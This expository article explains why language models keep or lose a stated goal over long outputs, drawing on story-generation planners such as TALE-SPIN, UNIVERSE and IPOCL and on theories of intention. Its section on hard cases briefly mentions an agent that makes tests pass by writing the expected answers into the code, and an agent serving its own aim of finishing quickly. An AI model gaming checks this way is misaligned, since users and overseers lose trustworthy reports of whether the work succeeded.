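# How language models keep or lose a stated goal over long outputs: evidence from story generation

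## How a language model writes a long text, and what story generators do

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people increasingly use them for long work, such as novels, conversations that go on for weeks, and programming jobs with hundreds of steps. Such work normally starts from a stated goal. A user might ask for a mystery in which the doctor turns out to be the murderer, or for a program that passes a given set of tests. By the three-hundredth page or step, the output may no longer serve that request. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI systems that carry out long tasks, lists quiet drift from the assigned goal as one of the typical ways these systems fail.

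Story generation is a branch of artificial intelligence in which researchers build programs that make up stories. Since the 1970s, long before chatbots could be asked to write novels, they have worked on how to bring a long sequence of events to a chosen ending while making each event sensible where it occurs. To do this, they had to define what a goal in a story is and what it takes to reach one.

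### One token at a time

Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the network takes the text so far and computes a probability for each token that might come next. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the network then starts again from the extended text. *Neural Story Planning* (2022) gives the rule for a program that writes stories this way. It draws word *wₙ* from the distribution

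P(*wₙ* | *w₁*, *w₂*, …, *wₙ₋₁*; θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training has set. The probability of a whole story is the product of these factors, one per word, and no factor refers to the ending.

Suppose the author wants the story to end with some event *E*. Under probability theory, the correct weight for each candidate next word *wₙ* is P(*wₙ* | *w₁*, …, *wₙ₋₁*) × P(*E* | *w₁*, …, *wₙ*). The first factor is how likely the word is given the text so far, and the second is how likely *E* is after the word is added. A plain language model computes the first factor. The second requires considering all the ways the story could continue, and the model has no separate part that computes it. Authors instead state the desired ending in the prompt, the text from which the model starts, and rely on training having made the next-word probabilities depend on it in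 the right way.

*Automated Story Generation as Question-Answering* (2021) states flatly that a neural language model alone cannot reach a specific end state, and that its stories lose coherence as they go on. The paper predates today's assistants, which developers train to follow instructions. Someone who puts the ending in the prompt now has a much better chance of getting it, at least in a short story. Experiments are needed to measure how much better that chance is, and up to what length.

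A model can draw on only a limited amount of text, called its context window. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself. The window holds a million tokens for most of Anthropic's current Claude models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to the company's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. A single response can run to 128,000 tokens, somewhat more than a third of *Moby-Dick*. A longer book takes several requests, and each one after the first has to include the earlier chapters, or a summary of them, as input. Because the model's own sentences become part of its input, a mistake in chapter three influences chapter four in the same way as the author's instructions do.

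The network draws on earlier text through attention. Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models* that the network scores how relevant other tokens are to the current one and gives more weight to information from those with high scores. In a sentence about a river, the word "river" helps the network interpret "bank" as the edge of the water. Many attention heads do this scoring in parallel and pick up different relationships, while a numerical code for each position records the word order. A request on page one can therefore directly affect a word on page three hundred if both are in the context window, but it shares the available attention with everything written in between.

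A language model usually holds a stated goal as a few sentences near the top of its context window, rather than as a separate setting like a thermostat's target temperature. Even the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application puts before a conversation, consists of tokens in the window like the rest. According to Anthropic's tutorial, all of a model's knowledge comes either from its weights (its parameters) or from the current context. The weights stay fixed while the model writes, so a user's new request can affect the output only through the context. The network may well form some internal representation of where the text is heading, but it has to derive that from the text in the window.

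Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a model can use that reasoning to plan a plot. The plan consists of tokens, so it lasts only as long as they stay in the context window, which depends partly on the product. According to Anthropic's documentation, the service keeps reasoning from earlier turns by default for certain newer Claude models and removes it automatically for certain older ones. If one of those older models plans a plot in its reasoning before writing chapter one, it no longer has that plan when it writes chapter two in a later turn, except for any parts it included in the visible answer.

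When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, an application can have the model summarise the conversation so far and then replace the original text with the summary. Anthropic calls this compaction and warns that it may drop details. After compaction, the context contains only the summary's wording of the user's goal, unless the application adds the original wording again.

### From base model to assistant

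In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs the network over an enormous collection of text and adjusts the parameters until it predicts the next token well. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a request for a story, it may write the story or more requests, since the web contains pages of both kinds.

All later training is called post-training. In instruction tuning, the developer continues next-token prediction on requests paired with example answers, as *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes. In preference training, people compare answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers more like the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers and makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can come from a second network trained to predict human preferences or, for mathematics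 and computer code, from a check of whether the answer is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the use of such checks as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Post-training can change a model's behaviour a great deal with little computing. Türkoğlu describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Human judges preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the largest InstructGPT models, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than two per cent of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3. Developers now rely on post-training much more heavily. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come more from post-training and extra computing at the time of use than from model size.

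Next-token prediction rewards a plausible next word. Preferences and scores apply to a finished answer, so they can teach a model something about how a whole text should turn out. Whether this helps a model write a novel depends on whether anyone scored answers of that length. Researchers also disagree about whether this training narrows the range of stories a model tells.

### Models that act

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model writes a request to use a tool such as a web browser or a command line. Software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the window. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the model reports that the job is done or the software stops it. Chen and colleagues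 call this software the harness. They find that it often limits how long a task the agent can finish, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

They also distinguish three meanings of "long": how much text a model can attend to at once, how many successive decisions a task requires, and whether information from one step or session remains available in a later one. An agent with a small window can take a thousand steps if its harness keeps summarising, while a model with a million-token window can still begin every session with nothing from the one before. A larger window therefore does not by itself keep an agent on its task.

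An agent's goal is stored as text in the context window, like the brief given to a model writing a novel. As the agent works, the window also accumulates error messages, web pages and file listings, much of which neither the user nor the model wrote.

### Two ways to build a story

Riedl and Young, in *Narrative Planning* (2010), borrow from literary theory the distinction between a story's events and its telling. The fabula is all the events in the order they happen in the story's world. The telling, or *sjuzet*, is a selection of these events, possibly in a different order. In a detective novel, the murder comes early in the fabula, but the reader learns how it happened in the last chapter. Cardona-Rivera, Jhala and colleagues, in *The Story So Far on Narrative Planning* (2024), divide the telling further into the choice and order of what to tell and the words, drawings or film that present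 it.

Classic story generators produce a fabula, the sequence of events in a story, and leave the wording to templates or a separate program. A language model produces the wording directly, and a reader has to reconstruct any fabula from the sentences. Unless somebody keeps a list of events, there is no definite record to check a later chapter against.

TALE-SPIN, which James Meehan built in the 1970s, is the standard example of a story generator that works by simulation. The program sets up a small world of animals with needs, beliefs and relationships, gives one of them a problem and works out what that animal would do. In one run, Joe Bear is hungry and wants honey. He does not know where any is, so finding out becomes a goal, and he asks Irving Bird, whom he considers a friend. Irving sends him to a beehive, where Henry Bee refuses to give up the honey. Joe tells Henry about some flowers,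 Henry flies off to them, and Joe eats the honey, walks home and falls asleep. Each action follows from what a character wants and believes at that moment. Nobody chose the ending, and the story stops because Joe has no more problems.

That is also the design's weakness. Riedl and Young cite Meehan's own observation that badly chosen character goals lead to very short, oddly structured stories. Dehn (1981), in *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN*, proposed that a program should simulate the author's mind as she makes up a story, rather than the story's world. Lebowitz (1985), in *Story Telling and Generalization*, objected that characters left to live their lives are unlikely to do anything as interesting as soap opera characters do, or to have lives that interlock as neatly.

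Lebowitz's program UNIVERSE starts from what the author wants. One of its goals, "churn", is to keep two lovers from being happy, even if no character wants this. The program has a library of plot fragments, each listing the goal it serves, the roles it needs and its subgoals. When asked to churn Liz and Neil and also to bring Neil together with Renee, it picked a fragment called "forced-marriage". Stephano threatens Liz, who tells Neil that she does not love him, and another character, Marlena, worries about Neil. The next subgoal was to involve Neil with somebody else. The program had two candidates for the seduction and chose Renee, which also met the second request. UNIVERSE produces new goals and events together rather than planning the whole serial before it starts telling it. But it keeps unmet goals on an explicit list and returns to that list however much story it has already produced.

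A planner in the full sense finds the whole sequence of actions first. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues set out the usual formal version, in which a state *s* is a set of facts. Each action *a* has preconditions PRE(*a*), facts ADD(*a*) that it makes true and facts DEL(*a*) that it makes false. The action can occur if PRE(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the state (*s* \ DEL(*a*)) ∪ ADD(*a*). The author supplies an initial state, the possible actions and a set of goal facts *G*, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions whose final state contains all of *G*. If the goal is that Han Solo should be unconscious, the planner may return two steps, in which Leia picks up a blaster and then stuns Han. The plan is sound, since stunning requires a weapon and the first step provides one. But it doesn't explain why Leia would stun a friend, because the only goal the planner uses is the author's.

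Planners are reliable, but *Neural Story Planning* points out that somebody has to write their library of actions by hand, whereas a language model can produce stories on any subject that its training text covers. In *The Tomato Festival*, Dueifi and Eger (2024) had a planner called Glaive fix the events and two versions of ChatGPT tell the story, and obtained texts of up to about 25,000 words. The models sometimes changed the planned events. In a plan for a western, Sally withdraws money for a dress and Robbie picks her pocket. One version of ChatGPT made Sally a partner in the theft, writing that "Robbie and Sally pickpocket dress money". The other had Sally withdrawing money "in her dress". The models wrote each chapter from a description of its plan step and the text of the previous chapter, and chapters often closed with "The end" while the plan still had events to come.

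On its own, a language model is closer to TALE-SPIN than to a planner, because it moves forward and chooses each step based on what came before. Unlike TALE-SPIN, it can have a description of the ending in its context window, but it may still stop before the plot gets there. It stops when it produces an end-of-text token or runs out of room, whereas a planner returns a story only once the goal facts hold.

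This difference raises the question of why a goal stated plainly at the top of the context window has less influence as the output grows, and which remedies restore that influence. A second question is whether training a model to do as the author asks makes its writing less varied. It is also unclear how much of the answer applies to agents, because a novelist can decide that the bridge was never mined, while an agent halfway through a task has to work with files it has already changed and messages it has already sent.

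## What it means to keep a goal: the author's aim and the characters' aims

The person who commissions a story wants it to end in a certain way, and its characters want things for themselves. To judge whether a program has kept its goal, we first have to specify which of these goals we mean.

Riedl and Young use a small example to distinguish the author's goal from the characters' goals. A king, a knight and a princess live in a castle with a tower that locks. The author wants a story that ends with the princess locked in the tower and the king dead, and gives these two facts to a planner as its goal set *G*. The planner may return a two-step plan in which the princess kills the king and then locks herself in the tower.

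The plan is sound, but like the plan in which Leia stuns Han, it leaves out the character's reasons. A reader will want to know why the princess killed the king and why she then shut herself away.

Riedl and Young reject the obvious repair, forbidding princesses to kill kings, because a princess would be justified in killing a king who was trying to harm her, and people in stories do lock themselves in towers to escape danger. Another repair, making the planner try believable-looking plans first, only changes the order of the search. The planner might then find a longer story, in which the princess and the knight fall in love, the king proposes, she refuses, he locks her up and the knight kills him. But if it finds the two-step version first, it stops there, because that version also solves the problem it was given.

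So Riedl and Young change the problem by distinguishing two kinds of goal. An *author goal* is a description of the world that the author wants the generator to bring about. A *character goal* is one that the audience perceives a character to pursue during some part of the fabula. In the longer story, no character has to want the author's whole outcome. The princess doesn't want to be in the tower, and the king doesn't want to die. The king wants to punish the princess only after she refuses him, and he doesn't keep that goal until the end. It would be odd if he didn't fight the knight for his life, but the author has already decided that he loses. When a generator fails to separate the two kinds of goal, the hero and villain seem to work together towards an ending that one of them should be resisting.

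### Characters left to themselves

TALE-SPIN, the simulator that sent Joe Bear looking for honey, has the opposite fault. Its characters sometimes behaved rationally without producing a story. Meehan wrote that "the purpose of the simulator is to model rational behavior", as quoted in Wardrip-Fruin (2008), *EP 5.1*. He called the outputs that had no story "mis-spun tales" and pinned them up in the corridors at Yale for everyone's amusement, as he recalls in a memoir published by Wardrip-Fruin (2006), in *The Story of Meehan’s Tale-Spin*.

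The clearest case is a fable by Aesop, in which a fox flatters a crow into singing so that it drops its cheese. Futility Closet's *Modern Literature* (2012) reprints a version written by a program, in which the crow notices that it is holding cheese, becomes hungry and swallows it. The fox then walks over to the crow, and the story ends. The program's rules worked correctly, since a hungry crow with cheese in its mouth should eat it. For the plot to work, the crow must not have thought of this by the time the fox arrives, but nothing in the program represented that requirement.

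Other mis-spun tales have different causes. In one, Henry Ant slips into a river and the program outputs "Gravity drowned", which Montfort and Kusnick, in *Off the Beaten Plot*, trace to Meehan's having implemented gravity as a character. This error comes from a faulty model of the world and has little to do with goals. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.5*, describes a subtler case. Arthur Bear asks George Bird where to find honey. George has nothing to gain by answering, but the program has him answer because he is somewhat kind. It doesn't pass this reason on to the routine that determines what he tells Arthur. That routine asks the user whether George feels deceptive towards Arthur, the user replies "a lot", and George lies, even though he is answering out of kindness. The program kept the goal of answering but lost the reason for it, and so pursued the goal in a way that defeated its purpose.

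According to Grand Text Auto (2008), the blog that carried Wardrip-Fruin's posts, the critic Espen Aarseth called TALE-SPIN a fiction device that does not work. That judgment is unfair because it considers only the program's failures, but even the successful tales are thin. A teacher of interactive narrative, commenting under Wardrip-Fruin's 2006 post, says that characters who independently pursue private goals usually produce "a problem-solving trace", and the Joe Bear story fits that description fairly well.

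### Bringing the author back

Dehn uses *The Empire Strikes Back* to argue for simulating the author instead of the world. In the film, Princess Leia and Han Solo take refuge with Solo's old friend Lando. A viewer will say they went there because they needed somewhere to hide while they repaired their ship. A world simulator could send them there for that reason only if someone had put Lando, his friendship with Solo and his dishonesty into the world before the action began, and left him idle until the ship broke down. Dehn finds it more plausible that an author invents Lando on the spot because she needs Solo out of the way for a while, so that Luke Skywalker can do something heroic and later repay a debt by rescuing Solo. On this account, the author adds reasons from within the storyworld afterwards to justify the invention. Dehn also holds that an author cannot compete or cooperate with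 her characters, because nothing in their world can hurt or benefit her.

UNIVERSE, Lebowitz's soap opera program, put this into practice. In *Planning Stories*, Lebowitz (1987) describes a run with a library of about 65 plot fragments. He asked the program to "churn" a married couple, Joshua and Fran, which meant keeping them unhappy. It found ten ways to do so and, with no basis for preferring one, chose a quarrel about money. When he added a second author goal, to bring Joshua together with a lawyer called Valerie, the program chose an accident, the only fragment sure to serve both goals. A spinal injury paralyses Fran. She doesn't want to ruin Joshua's life, so she pretends to blame him and tells him she no longer loves him.

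Fran has a good motive by the standards of the genre, but it came ready-made with the plot fragment. Riedl and Young (2004), in *An Intent-Driven Planner for Multi-Agent Story Generation*, object that the program selects actions by whether they serve the author's goal, without considering whether they make sense for the character. Lebowitz was fairly unconcerned about this. He wrote that readers accept odd combinations and fill in motivation themselves.

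A drama manager is a compromise between the two designs. Brenda Laurel proposed the idea in 1986, and Joseph Bates and colleagues built it in the Oz project at Carnegie Mellon University. The characters are autonomous programs with their own goals, as in TALE-SPIN, but a separate module oversees the plot and discreetly changes those goals when no story is emerging. A character may therefore change its goal for a reason outside the story. Bates and a colleague observed that people immersed in the story world are less likely to notice such inconsistencies, which helps with interactive drama but probably less with a novel.

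Riedl and Young, in *Character-Focused Narrative Generation for Execution in Virtual Worlds*, approached the compromise from the author's side. Their system builds a single plan for the whole story but gives each character an expert program that fills in the character's actions according to its habits and scruples. No expert can undo another's choices, so one may commit the story to a course that none of the others can complete. If that happens and there is no alternative draft, the system produces no story.

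### When a goal may be dropped

Dehn thought that an author's goals should change during writing. In her account, much of the work of making up a story is reformulating those goals. An author always aims both to achieve her current narrative goal and to find better ones, and Dehn considered finding better ones more important. If she is right, changing the ending can greatly improve a book, so a useful definition of drift can't count every change.

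The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a way to tell the cases apart in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He treats an intention as a commitment, not just a strong desire. Someone may want both to go out tonight and to stay at home. Once she intends to go out, she works out how to do it and rejects plans that conflict with it. She can still change her mind, but she doesn't reopen the question without a new reason. The commitment is useful because people don't have the time or attention to reconsider everything at every moment.

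Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned this idea into formal logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their central notion is the persistent goal. An agent has *p* as a persistent goal relative to a reason *q* if it believes that *p* is not yet true, has chosen that *p* be true later, and will keep to that choice at least until it believes one of the following:

- *p* is true;
- *p* can never be true;
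- *q*, the reason for wanting *p*, no longer holds.

"Intention Is Choice with Commitment" introduces the problem with a household robot whose owner asks it for a beer. The first version never brings one and explains that it intended to but decided to do something else. The manufacturer makes the robot more committed. The owner asks for a beer again, says "never mind" when he hears the brand, and gets the beer anyway. After another repair, he asks for his last bottle. The robot fetches it, smashes it on purpose, and later says that its specification lets it abandon goals that have become impossible.

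The first robot drifts from its goal. The second keeps its goal after the reason for it has gone, which is also a fault, though people who worry about drift seldom mention it. The third has a bad excuse because it must have stopped trying to deliver the beer before it deliberately smashed the bottle, when delivery was still possible.

Goal drift is moving away from the stated aim without a reason that justifies revising it. Cohen and Levesque's conditions are a good first list of such reasons, but stories require two adjustments. First, an author goal can't count as achieved partway through, because it describes the world after the last event. If the goal is for the princess to end up in the tower, and she is there by chapter three but escapes in chapter twenty, she has to be back there by the end. Riedl and Young's characters similarly try to restore a goal that another action has undone.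 Second, only the person who set the goal can revise it. Dehn's author may replace her ending with a better one because the goal is hers, but a program writing to someone else's order can only propose a better ending for that person to adopt.

### Hard cases

In the mystery where the doctor is supposed to be the murderer, the program gives the doctor an unbreakable alibi in chapter nine and convicts the gardener in the last chapter. The drift occurred in chapter nine, when the program wrote a scene that ruled out the ending it had been asked for. The alibi makes the doctor's guilt impossible, so convicting the gardener only revealed the earlier drift. If the user had demanded the alibi, writing it would not have been drift, because two of the user's own wishes would conflict, and the program ought to point that out. It also matters whether chapter nine can still be changed. A novelist with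 an unpublished draft can delete the alibi. UNIVERSE sometimes reaches a dead end in the story it is telling, and Lebowitz reports that it can often make a new plan from there.

A subgoal that takes over is harder to catch, because every step has a local justification. One of Dehn's story sketches concerns a shy man who takes a job as a door-to-door salesman and succeeds by sending form letters instead. His mother's illness is there to make the job urgent. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the illness is a goal held relative to another goal, and it lapses once the job is urgent enough. But a program could add a hospital scene, then a consultation, then a second opinion, until the book is about the mother. TALE-SPIN provides a clearer example. In another of its tales, reprinted by Futility Closet, Henry Crow has dropped his cheese and wants it back. Because the cheese is his, he tries to persuade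 himself to part with it. He offers himself a worm, but he doesn't know where any worms are, so he asks himself. Each subgoal follows correctly from the one before, but the program never checks whether Henry needs to bargain for cheese he already owns.

Finally, a story can reach its required ending by a cheat. Suppose the mystery wanders off into the gardener's love life for two hundred pages and the doctor then confesses in the last paragraph. The story would pass a test of the ending alone, because the final state contains the goal fact, but it still drifted, since those two hundred pages did not serve its aim and the confession only covers this up. When the princess kills the king and locks herself in, there is no drift, because both actions directly serve the author goal. The fault is in the statement of the goal, which left out something the author took for granted, so more persistence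 would not have helped. Much the same is true of a programming agent that makes a set of tests pass by writing the expected answers into the code.

### Where a prompted model fits

These terms fit fairly well when a user asks a language model for a novel. The request states the author goal, the model is the generator, and the characters have character goals if readers can identify them.

The roles of author and character are less distinct in an AI agent, because the model both chooses the steps and carries them out. Riedl and Young observe that conventional planning assumes that the agents who execute a plan intend its goal, and they drop that assumption because it makes for bad stories. The user of an AI agent needs the assumption to hold, so that the author's goal is also the character's goal. If another goal, such as getting the job over with, explains the agent's actions better, the agent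 is acting like a character with its own aims rather than as an assistant.

It can also be unclear who the author is, which matters because drift is always relative to somebody's stated aim. The developer shapes the model through training, a company may add a system prompt, and the user types a request. A user might ask for a story in which the king is killed, and the model might let him live because training has made it less likely to write killings. The story has then drifted from the user's aim, even though the model is behaving as the developer intended.

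Cohen and Levesque's conditions concern what an agent believes, and it is disputed whether language models have beliefs. For most purposes, one can instead ask whether anything in the context window supports the conclusion that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless. A character's goal can also be identified without settling the dispute, because its definition depends only on what an audience perceives. Researchers who measure goal drift in agents likewise have to rely largely on what the agents do. But the same actions may fit several goals, especially early in a task.

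Users tend to write what they want without saying why, and a summary of a long conversation may drop the reason even when they gave it. A model without the reason is in George Bird's situation. It can keep following the instruction, but it has to guess which ways of carrying it out would defeat the purpose, and it has no good way to notice when the purpose no longer applies.

A language model does not by itself keep the author's aim separate from the characters' aims. A planner can store the intended outcome in one place and each character's aims in another, but a context window holds them all as text. If the request is for a story in which the king dies, and the model writes ten chapters about his struggle to stay alive, the struggle takes up far more of the context than the request.

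## Causal links and frames of commitment: how narrative planners hold a story to its ending

Much of the early work on narrative planning used partial-order causal-link planning to guarantee that a story reaches its author's ending. This method starts from the ending and works backwards, recording what each event is for. Riedl and Young applied it to a small story based on Aladdin, which several later researchers have used as a test case.

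### Working backwards

At the start of the Aladdin problem, King Jafar, Jasmine and a knight called Aladdin are at a castle, and a dragon on a mountain has a magic lamp with a genie inside. The author wants Jafar and Jasmine to be married and the genie to be dead. The planner's library has eleven action templates, such as *travel*, *give* and *marry*. For a knight to *slay* a monster, both must be alive and in the same place, and the effect is that the monster is dead.

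A partial-order plan is a tuple ⟨*S*, *B*, *O*, *L*⟩, where

- *S* is the set of steps, the actions chosen so far;
- *B* is the set of bindings, which determine who or what fills each role in a step;
- *O* is the set of orderings, each requiring one step to come before another;
- *L* is the set of causal links. A link from *s* to *t* labelled *p* records that step *s* makes condition *p* true and that the later step *t* needs it.

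The orderings don't have to put all the steps in a single sequence. If two events don't affect each other, the plan leaves their order open.

The planner begins with two dummy steps. The start step has the initial state as its effects, and the end step has the author's goals as its preconditions. The planner then repeats this cycle:

1. Pick a condition that some step needs and no causal link supplies.
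2. Find a step that makes the condition true, either by reusing one already in the plan or by adding a new one from the library. The preconditions of a new step join the list of unmet conditions.
3. Record the causal link, and order the supplying step before the step that needs it.
4. Check whether any other step could undo a linked condition before the plan uses it, and if so, repair the plan.

If nothing can supply a condition, or the orderings contradict each other, the planner goes back to an earlier choice and tries a different option. It finishes when no problems remain.

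In the Aladdin problem, the planner can bring about the marriage with a *marry* step, which requires Jafar and Jasmine to love each other. The genie can cast a spell to make Jasmine love Jafar, but it must first be out of the lamp. Jafar can summon the genie if he has the lamp, and Aladdin can give him the lamp after taking it from the dragon's dead body. So Aladdin has to kill the dragon, which requires him to travel to the mountain. The planner finds this journey last, although it comes near the beginning of the story.

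The planner can meet the author's other goal by having Aladdin slay the genie, but the genie has to be alive to cast its spell. The plan contains a causal link from the start step to the spell, labelled "the genie is alive", and the slaying is a causal threat because it could fall between the two. A planner can repair a threat by moving the threatening step after the step that needs the condition or before the step that supplies it. It can also sometimes choose bindings that make the threatening step affect something else. Here, nothing can come before the start of the story, and the victim has to be the genie, so the planner orders the slaying after the spell.

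A causal link therefore protects a condition for as long as the story depends on it. In the mystery where the doctor is supposed to be the murderer, a planner could link an early event to the murder by the condition "the doctor has no alibi". If it then added a scene that gave the doctor an alibi, it would detect the threat immediately, rather than reach the last chapter and find the required ending impossible.

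Working backwards also keeps out events that don't contribute to the ending. The planner adds a step only when one of its effects supplies a condition the plan already needs, so a chain of causal links connects every step to the ending. This appears to suit readers. Riedl and Young cite a 1985 study by Trabasso and Sperry, which found that people are more likely to remember an event if it belongs to a causal chain ending in the story's outcome. However, the same rule excludes a false clue that only misleads the reader, unless the author makes the clue a goal.

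### Giving the characters reasons

A conventional causal-link planner solved the Aladdin problem with ten events. Aladdin goes to the mountain, kills the dragon, brings back the lamp and gives it to Jafar. Jafar summons the genie, which makes Jasmine fall in love with him. Jafar sees Jasmine and falls in love with her only after Aladdin kills the genie, and then they marry.

Every event contributes to the ending, but hardly any character has a reason to act. Nobody has asked Aladdin for the lamp. The genie casts its spell without being told to, because the spell's template requires only that the genie be free.

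Riedl and Young's Intent-Driven Partial Order Causal Link planner (IPOCL) adds information about motives. Each action template lists the characters who must intend the action. Some templates are happenings, such as falling in love at first sight, which nobody has to intend. An event can also have the effect intends(*a*, *g*), meaning that it is now reasonable for character *a* to adopt goal *g*.

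No template has an intention as a precondition. If *marry* required the groom to want this marriage, the planner could not produce a story in which he marries only to take revenge on someone else.

IPOCL groups a character's actions into frames of commitment. A frame consists of a character, a goal and the steps the character takes to achieve it, the last of which makes the goal true. Each frame also needs a motivating step, an earlier event that gives the character a reason to adopt the goal. A plan is complete only when all its preconditions are met, no causal threats remain and every action except the happenings belongs to at least one frame.

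Because the planner works backwards, it reaches a character's final action first and has to choose a motive for it. Riedl and Young illustrate this with a story whose author wants the President of the United States to become corrupt. The planner has a villain bribe him. The bribe has several effects, any of which could be the villain's goal. The planner picks control over the President, so the villain achieves the author's goal while pursuing his own.

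Besides unmet conditions and causal threats, IPOCL deals with three kinds of flaw:

- An open motivation flaw is a frame without a motivating step. The planner adds such a step or finds one already in the plan.
- An intent flaw arises when a character's action makes possible a later action by the same character. The planner must decide whether both serve the same goal, and it may decide that they don't.
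- An intentional threat is a pair of contradictory goals held by one character. The planner orders the frames so that the character finishes with one goal before pursuing the other.

If some action still belongs to no frame when the planner has repaired everything else, it backtracks.

IPOCL's version of the Aladdin story has thirteen events and five frames:

| Character | Goal | Motivating event | Actions |
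|---|---|---|---|
| Jafar | to be married to Jasmine | he sees her and falls in love | orders Aladdin to get the lamp, summons the genie, commands it to make Jasmine love him, marries her |
| Aladdin | for Jafar to have the lamp | Jafar's order | goes to the mountain, kills the dragon, takes the lamp, returns, hands it over |
| Genie | for Jasmine to love Jafar | Jafar's command | casts the spell |
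| Jasmine | to be married to Jafar | the spell | marries him |
| Aladdin | for the genie to be dead | the genie frightens him | kills the genie |

The three added events are Jafar's order to Aladdin, his command to the genie and the genie's frightening appearance. Each gives a character a reason to do something that was already in the shorter version. The planner also has to put Jafar's falling in love near the beginning, since it now explains his actions. His order to Aladdin is part of Jafar's own frame of commitment because it leads Aladdin to fetch something Jafar needs for his plan. No character wants either part of the author's ending when the story begins.

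### What readers made of the two versions

Riedl and Young tested whether readers understood the characters better in IPOCL's version. They turned both plans into simple English with templates and assigned 32 computer science undergraduates at random to read one or the other. The students rated answers to "why" questions from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). One possible answer to why Aladdin slew the dragon was "Because King Jafar ordered Aladdin to get the magic lamp for him." Riedl and Young had already classified the answers as good or poor using QUEST, an existing psychological model of how people answer questions about stories.

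Readers of the IPOCL story rated good answers 3.20 on average, and readers of the other story rated them 2.99. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* just under 0.06). The two groups rated poor answers 1.19 and 1.30 respectively (*p* below 0.05). Both differences are in the direction Riedl and Young predicted, but neither is large on a four-point scale.

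The comparison also has weaknesses. The IPOCL text was longer, and Riedl and Young did not control for length. They considered this unlikely to matter because readers tend to leave irrelevant sentences out of their mental picture of a story. More seriously, the longer text stated some motives outright, such as "Aladdin wants King Jafar to have the magic lamp", so readers could learn part of the explanation without inferring it from the events. The experiment also used only one story from each planner.

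Readers of the conventional story disagreed more about the good answers, with a standard deviation of 0.46 compared with 0.17. Riedl and Young found that people tend to accept a proposed motive when nothing in the story rules it out. This partly supports Lebowitz's view that readers will supply motivation themselves. It also makes a reader's impression of purpose weak evidence that the program had any record of a purpose.

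The study provides modest evidence that explicit motives make it easier to understand how a story reaches its ending. It does not show which planner is better at reaching an ending, since both did so by design.

### Characters who fail

In an IPOCL story, every character who acts on a goal achieves it, so a hero can't foil a villain's plan. The hero can only undo the result after the villain succeeds, by achieving a goal of his own.

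Haslum (2012), in *Narrative Planning: Compilations to Classical Planning*, explains what else the definition forbids. A character can't try several methods and fail with all but one, because each of his actions has to contribute to the final success. He also can't delegate a goal that he holds himself. Jafar can't order Aladdin to make Jasmine love him, because Aladdin could do it only by passing the task to the genie. Cohen and Levesque's account of persistent goals lets an agent give up once it believes success is impossible, but IPOCL can't represent a character doing so.

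Ware, Young and colleagues (2014), in *A Computational Model of Plan-Based Narrative Conflict at the Fabula Level*, describe a planner called CPOCL that leaves some causal threats in place so that characters' plans can fail. A conventional planner removes every threat because a threatened plan might not work, but a story needs that possibility for conflict. CPOCL marks each step as executed or non-executed. A non-executed step is one that a character intends to take but never does.

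In their Western example, a snake bites a boy called Timmy. His father, Hank, steals medicine from the general store and means to take it home, but the sheriff kills him in a shootout, and the shopkeeper takes the medicine back. The plan still includes the step in which Hank heals Timmy, though it is never executed. A causal link labelled "Hank has the medicine" connects the theft to the healing, and the shopkeeper's action threatens that link. This threat is the conflict between Hank and the shopkeeper, and Hank's unfinished plan explains why he stole the medicine.

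A non-executed step may never supply a condition for an executed one. This rule protects the author's ending, because Hank's plan can fail completely without removing anything the rest of the story depends on.

Ware and colleagues asked 27 people to list the conflicts in three short stories. CPOCL identified every conflict that enough readers agreed on, as well as some that few of them mentioned. One of these is in the Western, where the sheriff plans to take the medicine from Hank at the store, so CPOCL treats Hank's riding home as thwarting that plan. Readers seem to have regarded taking the medicine as the same action wherever it happens. The participants could see every character's current plan in a thought bubble, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have inferred those plans from ordinary text.

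In a second study, 30 people ranked four stories by how evenly matched the opponents were, how close they were to each other, how much was at stake and how well the conflict turned out for the protagonist. The model's rankings matched the most common human rankings on every measure except the stakes.

Glaive, the planner that Dueifi and Eger later combined with ChatGPT, also allows characters to fail, but it searches forwards from the initial state. Ware and Young (2014) demonstrate it on a simplified *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. The story's author wants the US Army to have the Ark and the Nazis to be dead. Indiana Jones digs up the Ark to give it to the army, but the Nazis take it from him at gunpoint. They open it and die, and the army takes it from their bodies.

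Indiana digs up the Ark to give it to the army, but his plan fails. Glaive justifies the digging by pointing to another branch of its search, where Indiana gives the Ark to the army himself. That branch can't be the story, because the Nazis survive in it. Glaive accepts an action if it belongs to a character's sensible plan in some branch, even if the plan fails in the branch that becomes the story.

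Because Glaive searches forwards, it loses one advantage of the older method, which requires every action to contribute to the ending. Glaive requires the author's goals to hold at the end and every action to make sense for the characters involved. A well-motivated detour is therefore valid, although its search favours short plans and so tends to exclude it.

### Fixing points along the way

If an author specifies only the ending, the planner fills in the middle of the story, usually by searching for a short route to that ending. Human authors often want more influence. In *Incorporating Authorial Intent into Generative Narrative Systems*, Riedl proposed letting them state further author goals, which can include situations that the story must pass through before the ending. For example, an author could require the hero to fail by the middle of the story, which IPOCL is unlikely to arrange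 by itself.

Researchers often compare these intermediate goals to landmarks. In planning, a landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every solution. In the Aladdin problem, the dragon's death is a landmark because nobody can get the lamp while the dragon is alive. But an author may want an intermediate goal to be met even when the story could reach its ending without it.

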